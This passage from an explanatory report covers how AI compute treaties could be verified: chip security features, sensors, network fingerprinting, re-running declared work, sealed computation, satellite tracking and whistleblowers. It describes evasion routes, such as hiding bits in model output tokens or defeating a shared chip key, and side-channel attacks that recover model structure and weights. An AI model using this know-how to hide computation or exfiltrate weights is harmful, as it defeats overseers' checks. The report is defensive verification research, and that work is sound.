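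Even a perfectly secure licence system could be abused, because it gives great power to whoever issues the licences. Ansari notes warnings that governments could use such controls oppressively, or that large AI companies could influence the rules to keep competitors out. Petrie and colleagues would let states require a quorum for changes to the rules, and would make it impossible to trigger the tamper response remotely. However, their design could block a chip that had gone, say, three months without a firmware update. Anyone able to withhold updates could therefore stop the chips, so the quorum would have to control routine updates as well.

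Cost is difficult to judge before anyone has built a full system. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers might accept a cost increase of 1% to 2% in typical circumstances, 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% with strong political support. For a data centre costing $1 billion, that would be $10 million to $200 million. O'Gara and colleagues also count the expense of repairs, since a sealed enclosure can keep technicians from reaching faulty parts. They think the chip itself may cost a small percentage more, because leading AI chips are already so expensive.

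Foreign buyers have the strongest reason to object, because a few countries, mainly the United States, would have power over equipment that others had paid for. Ansari points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency works with the consent of its members and can't switch off their nuclear facilities remotely. Shared control might make the mechanisms more acceptable, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

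Supporters reply that buyers might gain better access to chips in return. If a government could check how exported chips were being used, it might have less reason to ban sales to whole countries. In a follow-up report, CNAS (2024) proposes that the US Commerce Department define a set of security features and promise not to apply new restrictions to exported chips that have them. This would give chip companies a commercial reason to develop the features.

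## Combining sensors, network records and inspections

Chips with security features that resist tampering by their owners are probably years away, so for now a verifier would have to combine several weaker kinds of evidence, each covering only part of an operator's claim. A timed, signed reply limits how far away a chip can be, a current probe can detect undeclared work on one GPU, and an energy total sets only a loose limit (β) on hidden computation. None of them can reveal a building that the operator never declared.

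A verifier can combine methods so that one covers what another misses, or use several to check the same claim. The extra checks help less if they fail for the same reasons.

### Independent checks and shared failures

If three checks each miss a given violation 20% of the time, and their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

Now suppose the checks share a weakness that disables all of them 10% of the time. Each check still misses 20% of violations overall, so it must miss 11.1% in the remaining cases (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111 = 0.2). The chance that all three miss the violation is then:

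0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³ = 0.101

This is more than twelve times the figure for independent checks, and adding more checks hardly reduces it:

| Number of checks | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

Many methods for checking chips have weaknesses in common. Timed replies, identity reports and signed counter readings could all depend on one secret key in the chip, so anyone who stole that key could defeat all three. Two detectors that use the same reference recording of permitted work can also fail together, because Kimpson found that a little training in the recording can disable a detector without warning. Re-running some of the declared work would be a better second check because it doesn't use the recording.

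Adding checks also adds false alarms. If three independent checks each have a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, a verifier who acts on any single alarm catches 99.2% of violations but wrongly flags 3% of honest activity. Requiring two alarms out of three lowers detection to 89.6% and false alarms to 0.03%. A treaty might therefore call for questions after one alarm and an inspection after two.

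### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues group the possible checks into six layers. They argue that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance without the others.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record and sign what they run | Operators or manufacturers may defeat them, and a fix may require new chips |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy some of the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
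| Analog sensors | Meters help to estimate total computation, and trusted chips re-run some declared work | Estimating computation from power is imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Few people may know, and they may be loyal to the operator |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | States gather their own evidence | Other states can't easily check the findings |

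Power meters, current probes and antennas belong in the analog sensor layer. Baker and colleagues pair these sensors with re-running the declared work. Re-running tests whether that work gives the declared results, while the sensors test whether the chips did much other work.

They treat detecting training from its power pattern as a supplement to the main layers. Such a detector can distinguish training from inference, but it can't show which data went into a model or whether the model passed a safety test. The detector would be more valuable under a rule that limits only training.

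Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", but network taps and analog sensors both rely on sealed devices inside the operator's building and on trusted chips to analyse the data. A flaw in the seals or chips could therefore affect both. Staff reports would not depend on that equipment and could expose an attempt to defeat it, because an operator might need many people to tamper with thousands of devices or change a chip's design.

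### Accounting for every chip-hour

Inspectors can use the sensors to count the hours the chips were active, then subtract the hours the declared work should have needed. Suppose 1,000 H100s run for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours, and the operator declares work totalling 10^24 operations. At half the chips' peak speed, which is common in training, this work would take about 562,000 chip-hours, leaving 158,000 unexplained.

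The result depends heavily on the assumed speed. If the operator had found a way to run the declared work at 60% of peak speed, the work would have needed only 468,000 chip-hours. The verifier would then have counted 94,000 chip-hours as declared work when they were available for hidden computation.

A verifier can guard against this by assuming that the operator is very efficient, but an honest operator with slower software would then have unexplained hours. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such operators reach the assumed efficiency, possibly with compensation. The verifier could also compare each chip's power pattern with the pattern expected from the declared work, since a faster method might change the pattern.

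### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes recording all traffic between a cluster and the outside world, because hidden training is of little use to an operator who can't get the finished model out of the building.

A network tap on each cable would copy the traffic, and a gateway device would calculate hashes of it. The verifier would receive only the hashes and their arrival times. The operator would keep the original data, which might contain trade secrets and customers' messages. Later the verifier could choose some of the hashes and require the operator to bring the matching data to a secure facility. If the operator had changed the data, its hash would no longer match.

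Each side has to be sure that the other isn't using its equipment to cheat. The design uses glass splitters that divide the light in an optical cable, so the operator receives an exact copy of whatever the verifier receives. The operator can then calculate the hashes itself and confirm that nothing else is leaving, so the two sides don't need a processor that they both trust.

Ordinary network messages also contain fields that the sender can fill with random numbers, and an operator could hide information in them. The gateway overwrites these fields with numbers that neither the operator nor the verifier can choose. Each commits to a string of bits before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two strings by writing a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 wherever they match. If the operator's bits are 1011 and the verifier's are 0110, the result is 1101. The gateway sends messages on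 a fixed schedule because their timing could also carry information.

The largest remaining gap is in the text that the AI produces. Repeated runs of a model can give slightly different results, so a verifier has to accept small differences in the output, and an operator could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits could be hidden in each token. If a site with 200,000 GPUs produced 2,000 tokens a second on each, the operator could send out 40 million hidden bits a second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case in which every chip is busy and the operator controls all the output. The gap would close if inference gave exactly the same result every time, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has released software that is meant to do this with little loss of speed.

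Even without that gap, the method would not detect hidden computation itself. An operator could run secret computations and send out a result as short as "yes" or "no". Cankaya and colleagues also assume that guards or cameras prevent any other connection, such as a concealed radio link. Their taps do not limit what enters the building, and the method does not cover undeclared sites.

Missing data would not always be suspicious. Using Meta's records of one large training run, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. The two sides would have to agree beforehand how many failures are normal and what evidence the operator must provide when there are more.

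### Re-running a sample of the declared work

The stored traffic becomes useful evidence when the verifier can check that the declared computation really produces it. The verifier chooses some of the operator's records at random, runs the same model on the same inputs and compares the results. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

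1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Records checked | Chance of a find if 1% are false | Chance of a find if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The number of checks needed barely depends on the size of the site, so a verifier could check a service that handles billions of requests by re-running a few thousand. This assumes that checking a false record always exposes it, and that the operator commits to its records before learning which ones the verifier will choose. The verifier therefore has to receive the hashes at the time of the original work.

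The verifier may have to use the same type of AI chip as the operator, and may not trust that chip either. A small, simple computer that the verifier does trust can send the chip only the inputs and keep the operator's claimed result secret, so that a compromised chip can't just return the expected answer. Each side can also do the calculation on its own equipment and compare results. This works best if the machines come from different suppliers and run different software, since a shared flaw could give both the same wrong answer.

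Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. To make a result repeatable, operators would need to record details such as the software version and how many requests the chip processed together.

As an extra check on training, the verifier can start from one saved copy of the model, repeat some of the training steps and compare the result with the next saved copy. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator could prepare code or data that reproduces the expected result without doing the training as declared. They suggest requiring standard forms for the main steps of the program and checking the gradients with the verifier's own code, but these tests still need development.

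A mathematical proof could eventually replace the re-run and let the operator keep its data private, but producing one takes a lot of computation. The zkLLM system takes about 800 seconds of GPU time to prove that a model with 13 billion weights gave a certain answer. At that rate, a hundred GPUs could produce nearly 11,000 proofs a day. If the verifier chose the requests at random and every proof succeeded, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of all answers were falsely reported.

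### Sealed computation

Re-running a model can show that it gives a certain answer, but not which machine first produced that answer. Sealed computation is a proposed way to show that the work ran on a particular machine at a particular time.

The design runs two programs in the same protected area of a computer, a workload that runs the AI model and a small trusted program that controls the workload's connections. The user encrypts a question so that the workload needs a key from the trusted program to read it. Before handing over the key, the trusted program cuts the workload off from the network and signs a statement of the time, location and state of the machine. When the workload has an answer, it gives the trusted program a hash of it. The trusted program then restores the connections and signs a statement containing the hash.

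The workload cannot read the question until the connections are cut, and it must commit to its answer before they return, so no other computer can help. The user also includes a fresh random number with the question so that nobody can reuse old statements.

If the two statements are 12 seconds apart and the machine has one H100, it performed at most about 1.2 × 10^16 operations to produce the answer. The number could be much lower, because the workload could sit idle or return a stored answer. The trusted program can similarly limit where the machine could be by timing its messages to servers in known places.

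The proof depends on the protected area being secure, so a physical attack like TEE.fail could defeat it. It covers only the sealed session, so the verifier would need other evidence of how the chip was used for the rest of the day.

### What a verifier's sensors could give away

The signals that help a verifier can also help a spy. Maia, Xiao and colleagues, in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, put a three-dollar magnetic sensor on a GPU's power cable, the same kind of cable that Kimpson's probe clips round. From the sensor's readings they recovered the detailed structure of a neural network, including its sequence of layers and their settings.

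ModelSpy, a technique that Xiao, Feng and colleagues presented in 2026, recovered the full structure of neural networks from several metres away, even through walls. Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* reports that ModelSpy identified the arrangement of layers with up to 97.6% accuracy.

Recovering the weights would be more damaging, because they are what a developer pays to train. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered weights from a small two-layer network on a small Nvidia GPU with a probe close to the chip. In a separate exploratory test on a larger graphics card, they detected signs of a language model's activity and weights from 100 centimetres away through glass. They did not recover a whole language model, and a rack full of GPUs would be a much noisier target.

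Customers' messages could be at risk too. Many current language models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many small sub-networks, called experts, for each token. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages from a list of the chosen experts alone. They started with the correct list, so they did not show that a power or magnetic sensor could obtain it. When they added errors to the list, they still recovered text, but less of it.

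The simplest safeguard against a meter leaking a model's weights is to use a slower meter. A meter that takes ten readings a second and stores each in 16 bits produces 160 bits a second. Even if every bit came from the weights, it would need about 1,600 years to record one terabyte. A laboratory probe that takes ten million readings a second could record that much in 14 hours. The slow meter could still reveal how long each training iteration takes, which a competitor might find useful. But even ten readings a second may be more than is needed, since the facility-power detector that Kimpson and colleagues simulated needs only two.

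Detailed readings may be safe enough if they never leave the site. Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers the verifier supplies and secures in a room the operator controls. The verifier makes sure the computers do the right analysis. The operator blocks their connections, searches people as they leave and checks that only the agreed result gets out. At the strictest setting, that result would be a single "yes" or "no".

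The sensors need similar controls. Both sides could inspect a published design, and the operator could take apart a random sample of sensors to look for hidden parts. Inspectors could read the logs on site with the operator's staff present, as nuclear inspectors do.

Some protections against spies would make verification harder. Nuriyev and Kulp suggest shielding equipment, removing or securing nearby sensors, and adding extra calculations that blur the differences between experts. Shielding could also block a verifier's antenna, and extra calculations could hide training from a power meter. An honest operator could have good reasons to use either, so an agreement would need to specify which protections are allowed and where the verifier's sensors go.

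### Finding sites that nobody declared

Sensors, taps and re-runs all require a known site. The most developed public method for finding undeclared sites uses satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the research group finds large data centres from news reports and satellite images, then looks for building permits and company documents and estimates each site's power and computing capacity.

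Cooling equipment is a useful clue to a site's power use because nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes how analysts measure the chillers and cooling towers in an image to estimate the site's total power. That total is typically about 1.3 times the power capacity of the computing equipment, because cooling and other systems also use electricity.

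In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They estimate that it has up to 286 megawatts of power capacity for AI equipment and about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The comparison depends on which chips are inside, which an image of the roof does not show, because Huawei's chips do less work per watt than Nvidia's.

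Published estimates of China's data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), which counts more than 1,000 data centres in the country with a total capacity of over 24 gigawatts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's estimates are harder for others to repeat because it publishes its general method but not the details of how to analyse an image.

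A site small enough to hide could still support a large training run. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could pass 10^26 operations in about four months. By Parshall's figures, it would use about 16 megawatts with cooling, or one part in 1,500 of the Chinese total. An operator could also put the chips underground, house them in a building that looks like a factory, or split them among several smaller sites.

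A verifier could also use records to follow chips from the factory to their destruction, and ask to see a random sample along the way. If 1% of the chips on the register had disappeared, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. The register would have to be complete, but several million data-centre GPUs were in use before any such system existed. Smuggled chips would also be missing from the register.

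People who work on a model may notice violations that satellites and registers miss. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, not including staff at Microsoft, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. The chances are unlikely to be independent, because a government could select loyal staff and watch all of them. AI systems that do more of the engineering could also reduce the number of people who need to know about a violation.

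Whistleblower programmes and intelligence services already work in other fields. Whistleblowers contributed to about $2 billion or more in fines by the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2023, and national intelligence agencies have often alerted the International Atomic Energy Agency to violations. An attempt to hide a site can also create new witnesses. Baker and colleagues give the example of an underwater data centre, which satellites might miss but only a few companies know how to build.

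### What exists so far

Satellite tracking is the most mature of these methods. According to *AI data centers*, Epoch AI updated its open database on 23 November 2026. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could also start without new technology, though nobody knows how well they would work against a state determined to cheat.

Network fingerprinting is at an earlier stage. Cankaya and colleagues tested a software simulation that handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical data centre's external link can carry 100 billion. Most of the parts already exist, since other researchers have built devices that clean up traffic at that higher speed, and financial firms and military networks use taps and hashing. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months, perhaps with one AI server, a gateway and a machine to check the results.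 They have called for specialists in computer and physical security to attack the demonstration once it is built.

Sealed computation is still a design, and current probes have monitored only one GPU at a time. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that few people, if any, were working on most of the research problems they had listed. The main exceptions were work funded by $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million for hardware-enabled mechanisms, announced in 2025. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes, then attempts by the best available teams, possibly including intelligence agencies, to defeat the safeguards before mass production begins.
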